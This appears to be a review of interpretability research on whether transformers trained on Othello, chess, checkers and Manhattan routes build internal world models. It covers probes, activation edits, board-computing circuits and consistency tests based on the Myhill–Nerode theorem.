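Garg's floor leaves out flips, which limits what beating it can prove. A network could beat it with a crude rule, such as "a disc flips when the opponent plays next to it". Recovering 92% of the headroom takes much more than one crude rule, but a large collection of them might be enough.

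### Linear readout from random features

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that even a linear probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Suppose a network computes many random nonlinear functions of some underlying quantity. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these functions, and with enough of them the sum can approximate almost any smooth curve, including the straight line that returns the quantity itself. Building on earlier theory, they show that under fairly general conditions the error of the best linear probe approaches zero as the number of random functions grows.

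They checked this in a simulation where the state was a point in a square, described by two numbers. They turned each point into 256 random waves, fed these to a small network, and tried to read the two numbers back with a linear probe. With an untrained network, the probe succeeded almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide.

Their remedy is to run the prediction in reverse as well. An ordinary probe predicts the state z from the activations f. The reverse test predicts the activations from the state and measures how much of their variation this explains:

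R²(reverse) = 1 − E‖f − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f − E[f]‖²,

where E is an average over inputs, and W and μ are the best-fitting weights and constant. At a width of 1,024, the ordinary probe worked perfectly on trained and untrained networks alike. The reverse score was about 0.2 for the untrained network and 0.99 for one trained to report the two numbers with a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, it was 0.78. Geometrically, the trained network maps the square onto a flat plane, and the untrained one bends it into a saddle. A linear probe can recover the position of a point on either surface because it ignores the bending.

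A low reverse score rules out what Kutluozen and colleagues call a "linear world model", in which the state accounts for most of the variation in the activations, but a high score does not establish one. The definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg is looser in that it does not require the state to account for any particular share of the variation. A network could well rely on a direction that carries little of the variation, since later layers can amplify whatever they read, so a low reverse score is not evidence that the network ignores the state.

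Outside the simulation, the experiments concern vision models. Kutluozen and colleagues tested six pretrained vision models and found more structure than in a random map, but much less than a linear world model would have. We can't infer from these results how much of the variation in Othello-GPT's activations the board explains. The quantities tested were also mostly smooth, such as an object's position in a picture, and smooth quantities suit random features. An Othello board is very different, because swapping two moves can change the colour of several discs.

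Random features don't seem to explain the Othello result. If Othello-GPT's 512-number activations were wide enough for a probe to read the board from random features, probes on the untrained network should have found it. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe can read their black/white labels from the trained network, but it failed on the untrained one. Their linear probe's failure on the untrained network is less informative, because a linear probe can't read those labels even from the trained network.

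### Two ways to edit a square

Even with good controls, a probe can't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Cao and colleagues, for example, trained linear probes that distinguish legal moves from three kinds of illegal ones: playing on an occupied square, failing to outflank anything, and moving out of turn. They did not test whether pushing the activations towards one of these violations changes the model's behaviour, leaving that to future work.

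For the board itself, Li and colleagues did run such a test. They gave the model a partial game, chose one disc, and changed the activations until their nonlinear probe reported the opposite colour. A nonlinear probe has no single direction that means "E6 is black", so they searched for the change with gradient descent. In ordinary training, this method adjusts a probe's weights to reduce its error. Here the weights stayed fixed and the activation x moved instead:

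x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x,

where B′ is the board with the changed disc, p(x) is the probe's reading, L measures how far that reading is from B′, and α is the step size.

They edited only the activation at the latest move, but repeated the edit after every layer from the fourth onward. The activations at earlier moves still reflect the real game, and attention keeps bringing that information in. In one example, the disc they had flipped returned to its old colour one layer later, and the edit lasted only when they repeated it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg compare the residual stream to scratch paper on which several layers write the board while several layers read it. They acknowledge that this fits poorly with their definition of a world model, which splits the network at one layer.

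To score an edit, Li and colleagues compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the model's N most probable moves. They counted an error for each illegal move on the model's list and each legal move missing from it. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 2.68 errors without an edit and 0.12 with one. Because both lists have N moves, each illegal move on the model's list means that a legal one is missing, so any imperfect edit has at least two errors. An average of 0.12 therefore means that at least 94% of the edits produced exactly the right set of moves.

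Nanda and colleagues replaced the search with a single addition. A linear probe for mine/yours labels has one direction d for "E6 is mine", and they added a multiple of it to the residual stream:

x′ = x + αd.

The average error fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as with gradient descent. Adding the direction for "empty" could also erase a disc, which reduced the error from 2.73 to 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method. Erasing is a demanding test, because the input still contains the move that put the disc there and discs never leave an Othello board.

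Adding a vector is simpler, and I think also better evidence.

Gradient descent can find any change to 512 numbers that produces the desired probe output, including one that represents something else in the model. With the added vector, the probe fixes the direction beforehand, and only the length can be adjusted. Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for "the latest move flipped this disc". Subtracting it reduced the error from 1.69 to 0.49, a weaker but clear effect.

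Edits can also show which squares a prediction depends on. Li and colleagues changed the squares of a position one at a time and recorded how much each change lowered the probability of the model's preferred move. In the model trained on random games, the squares that affected the prediction were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the model trained on championship games, many other squares also affected it, as one would expect if strong players' choices depend on the wider position.

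### Boards that no game can reach

Li and colleagues ran another 1,000 edits that led to positions no sequence of legal moves can produce. The average error fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so these edits worked at least as well as the ordinary ones.

This rules out one way the other edits could have succeeded without a board representation. Changing a disc might have pushed the activations towards those of another game that the model had memorized, and the model might then have continued that game. No such game exists for an unreachable board. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026), a philosophical analysis of claims about what AI systems understand, takes the interventions as evidence of more than a correlation that only a researcher can exploit.

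This test does not rule out heuristics, however. Each edited board differs from a real position in a single square, so most of its local patterns also occur in real positions. A network that evaluated every move using a few rules about nearby squares would respond correctly to many unreachable boards, provided that the rules took their input from the edited representation.

### Overwriting the whole board

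Nanda and colleagues found that they had to edit several layers to change the model's predictions. Baldwin's *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* uses a model of the same design, trained on 5 million random games, and shows examples in which adding vectors of a suitable length after the fourth layer alone was enough, even to put a disc on an empty square.

Some of these edits had side effects. In one case, Baldwin changed A1 from white to black. This should not have affected the legal moves, but the model wrongly gave B4 a low probability. The probe showed that the edit had also turned B2 black, and the model's predictions were consistent with that board. The directions for the two squares overlap, either because the model doesn't keep the squares fully separate or because the probe picked up a correlation between them.

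Baldwin then replaced entire activations. A linear probe turns an activation of 512 numbers into scores for every square, and approximately inverting the probe gives an activation for any desired board. This new vector overwrote the model's activation at the latest move, including whatever the probe does not capture. The model still mostly separated legal from illegal moves on the new board. Across about 28,000 replacements, the best results came after layers 4 and 5, although the probe was most accurate at layer 6. The model largely restored the true board after replacements at earlier layers, while replacements at later layers erased what it had already computed about the legal moves.

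This experiment comes closer than single-square edits to showing that the board representation is sufficient for predicting legal moves. It also uses the most artificial of these edits, since no real game produces such activations, and Grant and colleagues' warning about dormant pathways applies especially to it. Still, a dormant pathway would be very unlikely to give roughly the right answer for thousands of different boards by chance.

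An accurate probe doesn't guarantee a successful edit. Baldwin trained another model on games in which each player usually moved towards a favourite corner, and a probe identified the corner with up to 99% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 93% on the original model, which had never seen such players, because the corner can mostly be inferred from the positions of the discs. Adding the probe's direction for a different corner could change the model's first choice but never eliminated the old preference, and stronger edits made the output incoherent.

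Hazineh and colleagues likewise found that their models use the linear board representation only in certain layers and at certain points in the game.

### Legal moves before the board

If the model first computed the board and then derived the legal moves from it, the complete board should appear in an earlier layer than the moves. To check this, Nanda and colleagues applied their probe after every layer and noted the first layer where it got all 64 squares right. They also applied the model's final output step after every layer to find the first layer where the N most probable moves were exactly the N legal ones.

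From about move 30, the legal moves were often right in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. The pattern remained when only 90% of the squares had to be correct, or only the squares that make the legal moves playable. These looser criteria were worth testing because a mistake in a distant corner need not affect any move, so requiring all 64 squares to be correct could be too strict.

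Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of these are legal moves, so a simpler method could do well. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model might combine the fact that a square is empty with features such as whether it lies on the edge or has the player's own discs around it. The board probe also becomes less accurate towards the end. They couldn't tell whether the model computes the board less accurately because it has a shortcut, or learned a shortcut because the board is hard for it to compute.

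The model still uses the board late in the game. On 1,000 positions after move 30, edits reduced the average error from 1.99 to 0.112, almost as low as over the whole game. Flipping a disc leaves the same squares empty, so a shortcut based only on empty squares could not have produced the new legal moves. Nanda and colleagues hypothesize that the model may have several circuits for the same task, or that it may make a quick guess in its early layers and use the board to refine it later. Either way, a successful edit shows that the board affects the answer but doesn't rule out that the model produces some answers without it.

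### Where edits stop working

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) tested the limits of such edits in chess in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*. They trained a 12-layer transformer on the moves of 94 million online games, then used linear probes to edit its activations, deleting the piece it was most likely to move. They measured how much probability the model then gave to moves that were legal without that piece. This averaged 88.8% over almost 500,000 interventions, compared with 41% when they left the activations alone. The 88.8% is an average probability, not the share of edits that worked, although they call it a success rate.

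This study's controls are better than those in the Othello studies. A random vector of the same length as the edit left the model's first choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, while the real edit left it unchanged 0.05% of the time. So the edit's effect depends on its direction, not only its length. The study also tested vectors from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations into many separate features without being told what to look for. Those vectors were barely better than no edit.

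In a preprint of the same study, Davis and colleagues found that probes were most accurate at layers 7 and 8, but edits worked best between layers 3 and 7. They explain that the model has not yet encoded the relevant information in the earliest layers and has already used it by the late ones. Baldwin's whole-board edits to Othello-GPT show the same mismatch, which is a good reason not to choose the layer for an edit by probe accuracy alone.

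In chess, edits worked worst when they deleted black queens on White's first rank, especially on a1. Black pawns become queens when they reach that rank, and the researchers suspect the poor results are connected to the model's difficulty in predicting these rare promotions. *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)* reports that the strength of an edit to a chess model should fall exponentially as the input gets longer if the output is to remain valid. An edit can therefore fail because it has the wrong strength or is made at the wrong layer, even when the model uses the representation, so failed edits are weaker evidence than successful ones.

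## How does the Othello model work out the board?

Othello-GPT's activations encode nearly the whole board, and the model uses this information to predict moves. How it computes the board is much less clear. A person would replay the game one move at a time, for up to 60 moves, but the model has only eight layers.

### Sixty moves, eight layers

Flips are hard to work out because they depend on earlier flips. When Black plays A4, the disc on B4 turns over only if it is white and a black disc closes off the line beyond it, and both conditions depend on earlier flips. Computing the flips for each move would therefore require the finished board from the move before. A layer can use only what earlier layers computed at previous moves, so, as Nanda and colleagues note, updating the board move by move would require as many layers as the longest game has moves.

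The model can, however, use half-finished boards. At move 30, the fourth layer can read whatever the first three layers worked out at earlier moves, even if some squares are still wrong. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) provides some evidence that this earlier work matters. It compares an ordinary six-layer Othello model with a "myopic" one, whose training doesn't reward it for computing something at one move just for use at later moves. Researchers using probes found a much weaker board representation in the myopic model. That model's training was also unstable and it predicted moves less well, so the missing preparation may not explain the whole difference. In the ordinary model, information prepared at earlier moves seemed to become more important as the game went on, but these measurements were noisy.

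### Which squares are occupied

The best-understood part is how the model determines which squares are empty. Apart from the four centre squares, which are never empty, a square is occupied once its token has appeared in the move list. The model only has to collect the tokens that have appeared, and Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer do this.

When the vector for a move is passed through the weights an attention head uses to copy information, the result points nearly opposite to the probe's direction for "this square is empty" (the average cosine similarity is −0.862). Copying "A4" to a later position thus amounts to writing "A4 is not empty" there. Before the first attention step, when the residual stream contains only the latest move and its place in the sequence, a probe correctly classified squares as empty or occupied 76.8% of the time. Immediately after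 that step, it was right 98.9% of the time.

In 2024, student researchers whom Nanda supervised in MATS, a mentorship programme, traced this circuit in more detail. Their note *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* reports that each playable square seems to have its own neuron (a single unit of an MLP) in the first layer that fires only when a player has just played there. One attention head brings in the previous move, and another brings in the move before that. Other heads attend to all the earlier moves of one player and could supply the remaining moves, but the researchers did not check this last step.

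Heads that attend to one player's moves are also useful for working out who owns each disc. Nanda and colleagues found two heads in the first layer that attend only to the moves of the player about to move and three that attend only to the opponent's. Hazineh and colleagues saw the same division in their models, along with heads that focus on the most recent moves or the first one. A head that copies only one player's moves can indicate who placed a disc as well as where. This would be enough to construct the board as if no disc ever flipped, which gets about 81% of squares right.

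### Which discs flip

Nanda and colleagues also trained a linear probe to identify the discs flipped by the latest move. Most discs don't flip on any given move, so a probe that always answered "not flipped" would have a high accuracy. They therefore reported the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P (precision) is the share of discs the probe calls flipped that really did flip, and R (recall) is the share of flipped discs that it finds. F1 is high only if both are high. It rose from 0.75 at the earliest layer to 0.97 at the sixth.

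The model uses this information, since subtracting the "flipped" direction cut the average error from 1.69 to 0.49, as mentioned earlier. Cao and colleagues provide a cleaner test of whether the board representation responds to flips. They collected 1,000 positions in which a move flipped exactly one disc and compared that move with another legal move that left the disc alone, keeping the players and all previous moves the same. The probe's score for "mine" over "yours" on that square differed by about 14 between the two moves, which changes the odds by a factor of about a million.

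In mine/yours coding, every disc's label reverses when the turn passes. A flip reverses it again, so a flipped disc keeps its label. The new board is therefore the old one with every label reversed except those of the flipped discs, plus the disc just played. The model can't calculate the board this way move by move for a whole game, for the reason given above.

The model might do something similar with half-finished boards. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Jim Maar proposes a "Previous Color Circuit", in which attention layers copy the colour of each disc from earlier moves. Maar describes this as a rough approximation. The MLPs would then need to work out which discs the latest move flips. Maar developed a theory of how they do this but then disproved it, so this part remains unexplained.

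The model seems to start working out the board in its first layer. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used a method related to sparse autoencoders to list what each layer adds to the residual stream. The first layer has features for a move on a particular square that flips a particular neighbouring disc. Features for the owner of a disc are common from the second to the fifth layer, and features for legal moves appear in the sixth.

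### A rule about four squares

The students' explanation is that the model works out who owns each disc with a large number of separate rules, each covering a few squares and each sometimes wrong. They call this a "bag of heuristics". Their main example, described in *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, concerns A4, on the top edge of the board, and the three squares directly below it. One neuron in the second layer follows this rule:

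> If a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

The rule makes sense as a guess because a player who plays A4 has often outflanked discs in the column below. Those discs now belong to that player, who is the opponent of whoever moves next.

In a set of 50 games, the neuron fired on A4 in all but the six where B4 or C4 was still empty. In 37 of the 44 games where it fired, B4 and C4 both belonged to the player who had played A4. In the other seven, at least one belonged to the player about to move, so the neuron pushed the board representation in the wrong direction.

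One of these mistakes came at the 26th move of a game. A player put a disc on A4, but B4 and C4 still belonged to the opponent afterwards. The player can't have had a disc closing off the column further down, or B4 and C4 would have flipped, so the move must have outflanked discs along the top row or a diagonal. The neuron fired anyway, because its rule depends only on whether the two squares are occupied, not on who owns them or what lies beyond. After the third layer, the probe gave both squares a probability above 80% of being "yours". After the fourth, it gave neither owner more than 80%. After the fifth, it correctly gave "mine" more than 80%. The model also reached the right answer by the fifth layer in the other six games.

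The students could partly explain how the neuron detects empty squares. Another neuron, in the first layer, suppresses the neuron when B4 is empty, and three attention heads supply information about whether B4 appears earlier in the move list. The students did not trace the equivalent check for C4.

This account of one neuron is convincing, but it explains only a small part of one calculation. In the position where the students discovered the rule, the probe's reading for C4 went from uncertain after the first layer to "yours" after the second. The neuron contributed about 37% of that shift, and about 60% of its activation came from the move on A4, so the rule accounts for 20–25% of the shift. The students conjecture that thousands of similar rules produce the rest of the board. Their evidence is that the probe's readings for many squares go up and down repeatedly over the first five layers,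 as one would expect if imperfect rules were correcting each other. Maar regards the failed theory of flips as mild evidence against the students' account of what individual neurons do.

### From the board to the legal moves

There is much more evidence of simple rules in the second half of the task, finding the legal moves on a given board. The students use "pattern" to mean a line of discs that makes a move legal. From a corner, a pattern can run in three directions and contain one to six opposing discs, which makes 18 patterns. The students counted 1,036 for the whole board.

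Researchers treated each neuron as detecting a pattern whenever its activation exceeded a threshold. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons had an F1 score above 0.99 for a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. Such neurons in the fifth, sixth and seventh layers covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns. Lowering the F1 cutoff to 0.9 and including all neurons raised the share to 90.6%. These figures probably understate the coverage because, by my count, the 1,036 patterns include 76 for the four centre squares, where nobody can ever play. Leaving these out would raise the two shares to about 81% and 98%.

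Disabling one of these neurons in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and barely affected other moves. In the last layer, disabling a pattern neuron raised the probability of its move by 15% on average, so these neurons suppress legal moves. The students suspect this is because the training games consist of random moves, so the model does best by giving every legal move the same probability. A move legal in three directions might otherwise get more support than a move legal in only one direction, and the last layer could be evening this out.

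In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such neurons. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, to predict its activation from the contents of the squares, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Each path through a tree had at most four questions, enough to check an empty square, two opposing discs and the player's own disc at the end. Checking a longer line takes at least five questions, so deeper trees might well explain more neurons.

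Singh and colleagues then replaced the well-explained neurons with their trees. The model still predicted legal moves accurately, whereas removing the same neurons sharply reduced its accuracy. They also disabled only the neurons for one pattern, such as a diagonal line that makes H3 legal. They compared positions where H3 was legal because of that diagonal with positions where it was legal for a different reason. Averaged over all 60 playable squares, the move's probability fell by 0.057 when the disabled pattern made it legal and by 0.031 when it was legal for a different reason. It fell below 1% of its original value in 5.8% of the first group and 1.5% of the second. The neurons therefore contribute to the moves their trees describe, but the model usually still gives the move substantial probability without them. Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms.

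"Heuristic" is a misleading name for most of these pattern neurons. The rule about A4 is a heuristic because it can be wrong even when the neuron implements it perfectly. A complete set of pattern detectors would never be wrong, since a move is legal exactly when one of the patterns is present. These neurons are good evidence of how the model uses the board, but they provide little evidence of how it computes the board. Singh and colleagues found fewer rule-based neurons in the earlier layers, where that computation takes place, and they did not study the mechanism for flips.

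### What an illegal move does to the activations

To study the rules the model has learned, Cao and colleagues replaced single moves in randomly generated legal games with illegal ones and recorded the activations after the sixth layer. A linear probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94, which means that it rated a randomly chosen illegal move as more likely to be illegal than a randomly chosen legal one 94% of the time. Another probe, which also classified the kind of violation, was right 77.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

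Surprisingly, the model was worst at recognising the violation of playing on an occupied square, even though it works out occupancy first. The circuit for empty squares suggests a possible reason. Playing C4 a second time writes "C4 is not empty" again, which the model may not easily distinguish from playing it once.

Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activation z moves from one turn to the next,

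dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖,

and compares this with the usual distance at that point in a legal game. Steps tended to be unusually short from an illegal move onwards. The detector's AUROC was only about 0.68, where 0.5 is chance, or about 0.75 when they measured the steps between the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. It worked best for moves that outflank nothing, at about 0.76 on the original activations.

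The training games contained no illegal moves, so the model had no examples to teach it a separate response to them. Its activations apparently depend on whether a move fits the board. Either a bag of rules or a general procedure could have this effect, so the result doesn't help much in choosing between them. The model does follow the rules well over long stretches. When it generated 1,000 games by sampling from its own predictions, 885 contained no illegal move.

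### Do many local rules rule out an algorithm?

The students could not rule out that the model uses a single, succinct algorithm, but their best guess was that it has only the bag of heuristics. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* compares such a model to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of planets reasonably well by adding circles to circles. On this view, the model's picture of the board is neither compact nor abstract, and it could not easily adapt to a 10×10 board.

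Commenters on the students' work objected that any fast parallel computation looks like a mass of local checks. One example was a circuit that adds two binary numbers in a fixed number of steps, however long the numbers are. To do this, it works out every carry separately instead of passing carries from right to left one at a time. A position receives a carry if both numbers have a 1 at some position to its right and at least one of them has a 1 at every position in between. Someone who examined the circuit would find many such checks and nothing resembling the method taught in school, even though the checks all follow the same rule.

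The rule for legal moves in Othello has almost the same form. Let Yₙ mean that the nth square from the move holds an opposing disc, and Mₙ that it holds one of the player's own. An empty square is a legal move along a given line if

(Y₁ and M₂) or (Y₁ and Y₂ and M₃) or (Y₁ and Y₂ and Y₃ and M₄) or …

Applying this formula to every square and direction generates all 1,036 patterns. A program that looped over the board would check the same patterns, and if a transformer checked them in parallel, no loop would be visible. Finding hundreds of neurons that each detect a few patterns is therefore not evidence against the model using an algorithm.

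A better test of whether the model has learned an algorithm is whether a short description generates all the local rules. The rules of Othello are such a description for legal moves, and the pattern neurons match them closely, but nobody has found one for the board itself. The rule about A4 is harder to explain as part of an algorithm than the pattern neurons are, because it gives wrong answers that later layers must correct. This isn't conclusive, since complicated parallel circuits can also contain false branches that other parts suppress. One commenter argued that a transformer may have to work this way, because it has to start from boards that are only probably right. But this objection shows only that a short description could exist, and if we counted every messy collection of rules as an algorithm, the claim that the model has learned one would mean nothing.

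Testing Othello-GPT on a 10×10 board wouldn't settle the matter either, because the model has no tokens for the extra squares. Similarly, an addition circuit built for eight-digit numbers can't add ten-digit ones, even though the same short description generates the circuits for both.

### Evidence that would decide it

The most direct evidence would be a short program that generates the model's rules for flips on every square. Researchers could replace the corresponding neurons with the program's output, as Singh and colleagues did with their trees, and check whether the model still computes the right board. The students similarly planned to rebuild the model by hand from the rules they discovered. If the rebuilt model needed thousands of unrelated rules, that would support the bag-of-heuristics explanation, although the students could still have missed a shorter description.

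The symmetry of the board may allow a shorter description. If one procedure generates the rules, the neuron for A4 should have close counterparts for the mirror-image square A5 and for squares on the other edges. The students report that the A4 rule does not hold when shifted to other parts of the board. But Lee and colleagues found that a probe can read the board accurately even when the vector for each square has to be built from one part for its row and one for its column. Rules written with these shared parts could be much shorter than a separate list for every square, but Lee and colleagues did not study whether the model computes anything with these parts.

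A stronger test would be to remove every game in which a move on A4 flips discs in the column below from the training data, then check whether the trained model flips those discs correctly. A model that learns a separate rule for each place on the board would have no examples from which to learn this one, so success would suggest that the model shares what it learns between squares.

If the model uses a bag of heuristics, its errors should cluster in rare arrangements of discs that those heuristics handle badly. If it uses a general procedure limited by the number of layers, errors should become more common as the chain of earlier flips that determines a disc's colour gets longer, even when the arrangement is ordinary.

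Finally, the result may depend on the size of the model. The students suspect that Othello-GPT is far larger than the game requires, which leaves room for many special rules. They suggest training models of different sizes, since a smaller one might have to find a method with fewer rules, though it might just play worse. One commenter tried to think of a more systematic method that would fit into a transformer of this shape and couldn't come up with much.

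## Do models trained on chess moves or street routes keep a consistent state?

A chess square has 13 possible states, since it can be empty or hold any of six kinds of piece in either colour, while an Othello square has only three. Some legal chess moves also depend on facts the board doesn't show, such as whether the king has moved before. Updating the board after a move is often simpler than in Othello, though, because most chess moves change only two squares. Researchers also have many more human chess games to train on.

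### Prompting a model for the position of a piece

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) tested chess models without a probe. They wrote each move with one token for the starting square and one for the destination, so "f1b5" moves whatever is on f1 to b5. Given a game followed by "f1", the model should predict a square that the piece on f1 can reach. If that piece is a bishop and the model predicts g1, the model may have lost track of what is on f1, because no bishop can move from f1 to g1.

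Toshniwal and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on up to 200,000 high-quality games and tested it on 1,000 positions from 51 to 100 moves into a game. No test game began with a sequence from the training data. When given the square of the piece that the player moved next, the model predicted a legal destination 97.7% of the time. When given the square of another movable piece, it did so 91.9% of the time. The researchers attribute the difference to the training games containing few senseless moves, since these other pieces often have no sensible move. With only 15,000 training games, the two rates fell to 74.0% and 65.5%.

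An illegal destination could mean that the model has misplaced a piece or that it has misapplied a rule. To test piece locations more directly, the researchers added the letter of the moving piece to a random 15% of the moves in training. They then ended prompts with a letter, such as "N" for knight, and checked whether the model named the square of a knight that could move. The model was right every time when the letter matched the kind of piece that moved next in the game, and 99.6% of the time when it didn't. So the illegal destinations probably come more from errors about how pieces can move than from errors about where they are.

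The researchers also limited each attention layer to the latest 50 tokens, or about 25 moves. A person looking at a chessboard can forget the earlier moves, but a transformer works from the whole list each time. With the limit, the share of legal destinations fell from 97.7% to 95.8% for the largest training set and from 92.9% to 86.0% for 50,000 games. The drop may be small because information can still travel further than 50 tokens by passing through several layers.

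### Editing the board and the player's skill

Nanda and colleagues' linear edits worked on the Othello model trained on random games, but the same techniques gave poor results on a model trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human Othello dataset was too small, and trained chess models on about 120 times as many games, 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Each token was a single character, so the models also had to learn which characters make up a move.

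The larger model, with 16 layers and 50 million weights, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It scored 64% against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish, counting a draw as half a win. Every game in a sample of 100 had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the model wasn't just replaying memorised games.

Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network. The untrained network's figure is high partly because at least half of a chessboard is always empty. The difference is clearer in the F1 scores for individual kinds of piece, which were above 0.97 for the trained models and below 0.7 for the untrained ones.

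To delete the piece that the model was about to move, Karvonen then subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square, leaving the moves in the input unchanged. Over 5,000 positions, the share of the model's moves that were legal on the board without that piece rose from 40.5% to 92.0%. Adjusting the strength of the edit for each position raised this to about 98%, but this requires checking which strength works. The edits also had side effects, such as making the probe's readings of other pawns less distinct. Still, the results show that a model trained on human games can have a board representation that affects its moves.

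The model also represents the players' skill, which isn't shown on the board. A linear probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. To change the model's level of play, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and added the difference to the activations during play. From the normal starting position, this raised the model's score against Stockfish only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting the difference lowered it to 11.9%.

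The vector helped much more in games that began with 20 random moves, where it raised the score from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that random moves look like weak play, so the model predicts more weak moves. The skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skilled, which supports this explanation. The model's bad moves in these games are therefore not good evidence that it has lost track of the board.

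*CheckersGPT* (Joshi, Sharma and Modi, 2024) found that probes on a checkers model identified the state of about 87% of the playable squares correctly, compared with 76% on an untrained network. Accuracy was about the same for a model that was trained on random games and seldom produced valid moves, so a partly readable board doesn't guarantee legal play.

### Same state or different state?

Legal moves and accurate probes leave open whether a model treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state. Take three ways to begin a chess game:

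- g1f3, g8f6, b1c3
- b1c3, g8f6, g1f3
- g1f3, g8f6, b1a3

The first two move sequences lead to the same position, with White's knights on c3 and f3. The third puts a knight on a3 instead of c3. A model that tracks the state should treat the first two sequences alike and the third differently.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about simple computing machines, makes it possible to test whether a model keeps a consistent state from its outputs alone. Two histories are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. The theorem shows that a machine with finitely many states can recognise the legal sequences exactly when there are finitely many groups of equivalent histories, and that these groups are the states of the smallest such machine.

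Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) derived two measures from this theorem in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. The first, sequence compression, takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. In the example, the model should accept "b8c6, c3d5" after both of the first two histories, and it fails if it accepts this continuation after only one of them.

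The second, sequence distinction, takes two histories that lead to different states and looks for the shortest continuations that are legal after one but not the other. After the first and third histories, Black has the same 22 legal moves, so the next move alone can't reveal whether the model has confused the two positions. Two-move continuations can, because "b8c6, c3d5" is legal only after the first history and "b8c6, a3b5" only after the third. Recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

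Both measures are necessary because a model that accepted every continuation would treat all histories alike. It would pass the compression test perfectly but fail to distinguish histories that lead to different states.

Language models give every token some probability, so researchers have to choose a cutoff above which a continuation counts as accepted. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, criticise this cutoff as ad hoc. Passing both tests wouldn't show that the model holds a complete board at every move, because a transformer can process the whole history again at the next turn and compute only then that the knight is on a3.

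In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) use a similar idea to score boards that a model writes out. They generate random continuations from the model's board and check whether these are legal on the real one. Counting correct squares can be misleading, because a board missing only a king has over 98% of its squares right but makes no sense as a position. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the moves of 10,000 human games cut off after 5 to 50 moves. The share of four-move continuations that were legal on the real board fell from about 0.6 to 0.015 as the games got longer. The result depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a badly written board doesn't prove that the model lacks a more accurate internal one.

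### Detours in Manhattan and in Othello

Vafa, Chen and colleagues applied their measures to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan. The state is the current intersection and the destination, and a legal continuation is a drivable route that gets there. Some models were trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes, and another on random routes. Almost all the turns the models predicted were legal, and probes could usually identify the current intersection. But the models trained on efficient routes did badly on both measures, often treating two routes to the same intersection differently. The model trained on random routes did much better.

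The researchers also tried to reconstruct the map implied by the models' routes. The result included streets that don't exist, some of which would have to pass over other streets. They also tested whether the models could handle detours by replacing some of their turns with other legal ones. A driver with a good map could find another way from the new intersection, but the models trained on efficient routes often failed to, even with few detours. The model trained on random routes again did much better.

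The reconstructed maps are weaker evidence about what is inside the models, because Beckmann and colleagues found a faithful map in the model trained on random routes.

The Othello results were similar. As Cao and colleagues recount, the model trained on championship games accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after a different opening that led to the same board. When researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The model trained on random games did not have these problems.

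Part of this contrast could arise even if both models tracked the board perfectly. In random games, the board contains everything useful for predicting the next move, so the best prediction is the same after any two histories that lead to the same board. In human games, the history also gives information about the players. Two strong players and two beginners may reach the same position in different ways and then continue differently. Karvonen's model does estimate skill, and a model that uses this information should sometimes give the same legal move different probabilities on the same board. But differences in skill can't explain illegal moves after a detour, because the legal moves are the same however weak the players are.

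### Fitting a model to a new task

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test what a trained model assumes when it learns something new. They fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on a few examples from a new task whose answers depend on the state, then look at how it generalizes to other inputs. A model inclined to use the state should give the same answer for any two histories that lead to the same state, and it shouldn't automatically apply what it learns about one state to another.

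In one experiment, a transformer learned to predict planetary orbits accurately. When researchers fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions did not follow anything like Newton's law of gravitation. The formulas that best described them made little physical sense and varied with the data.

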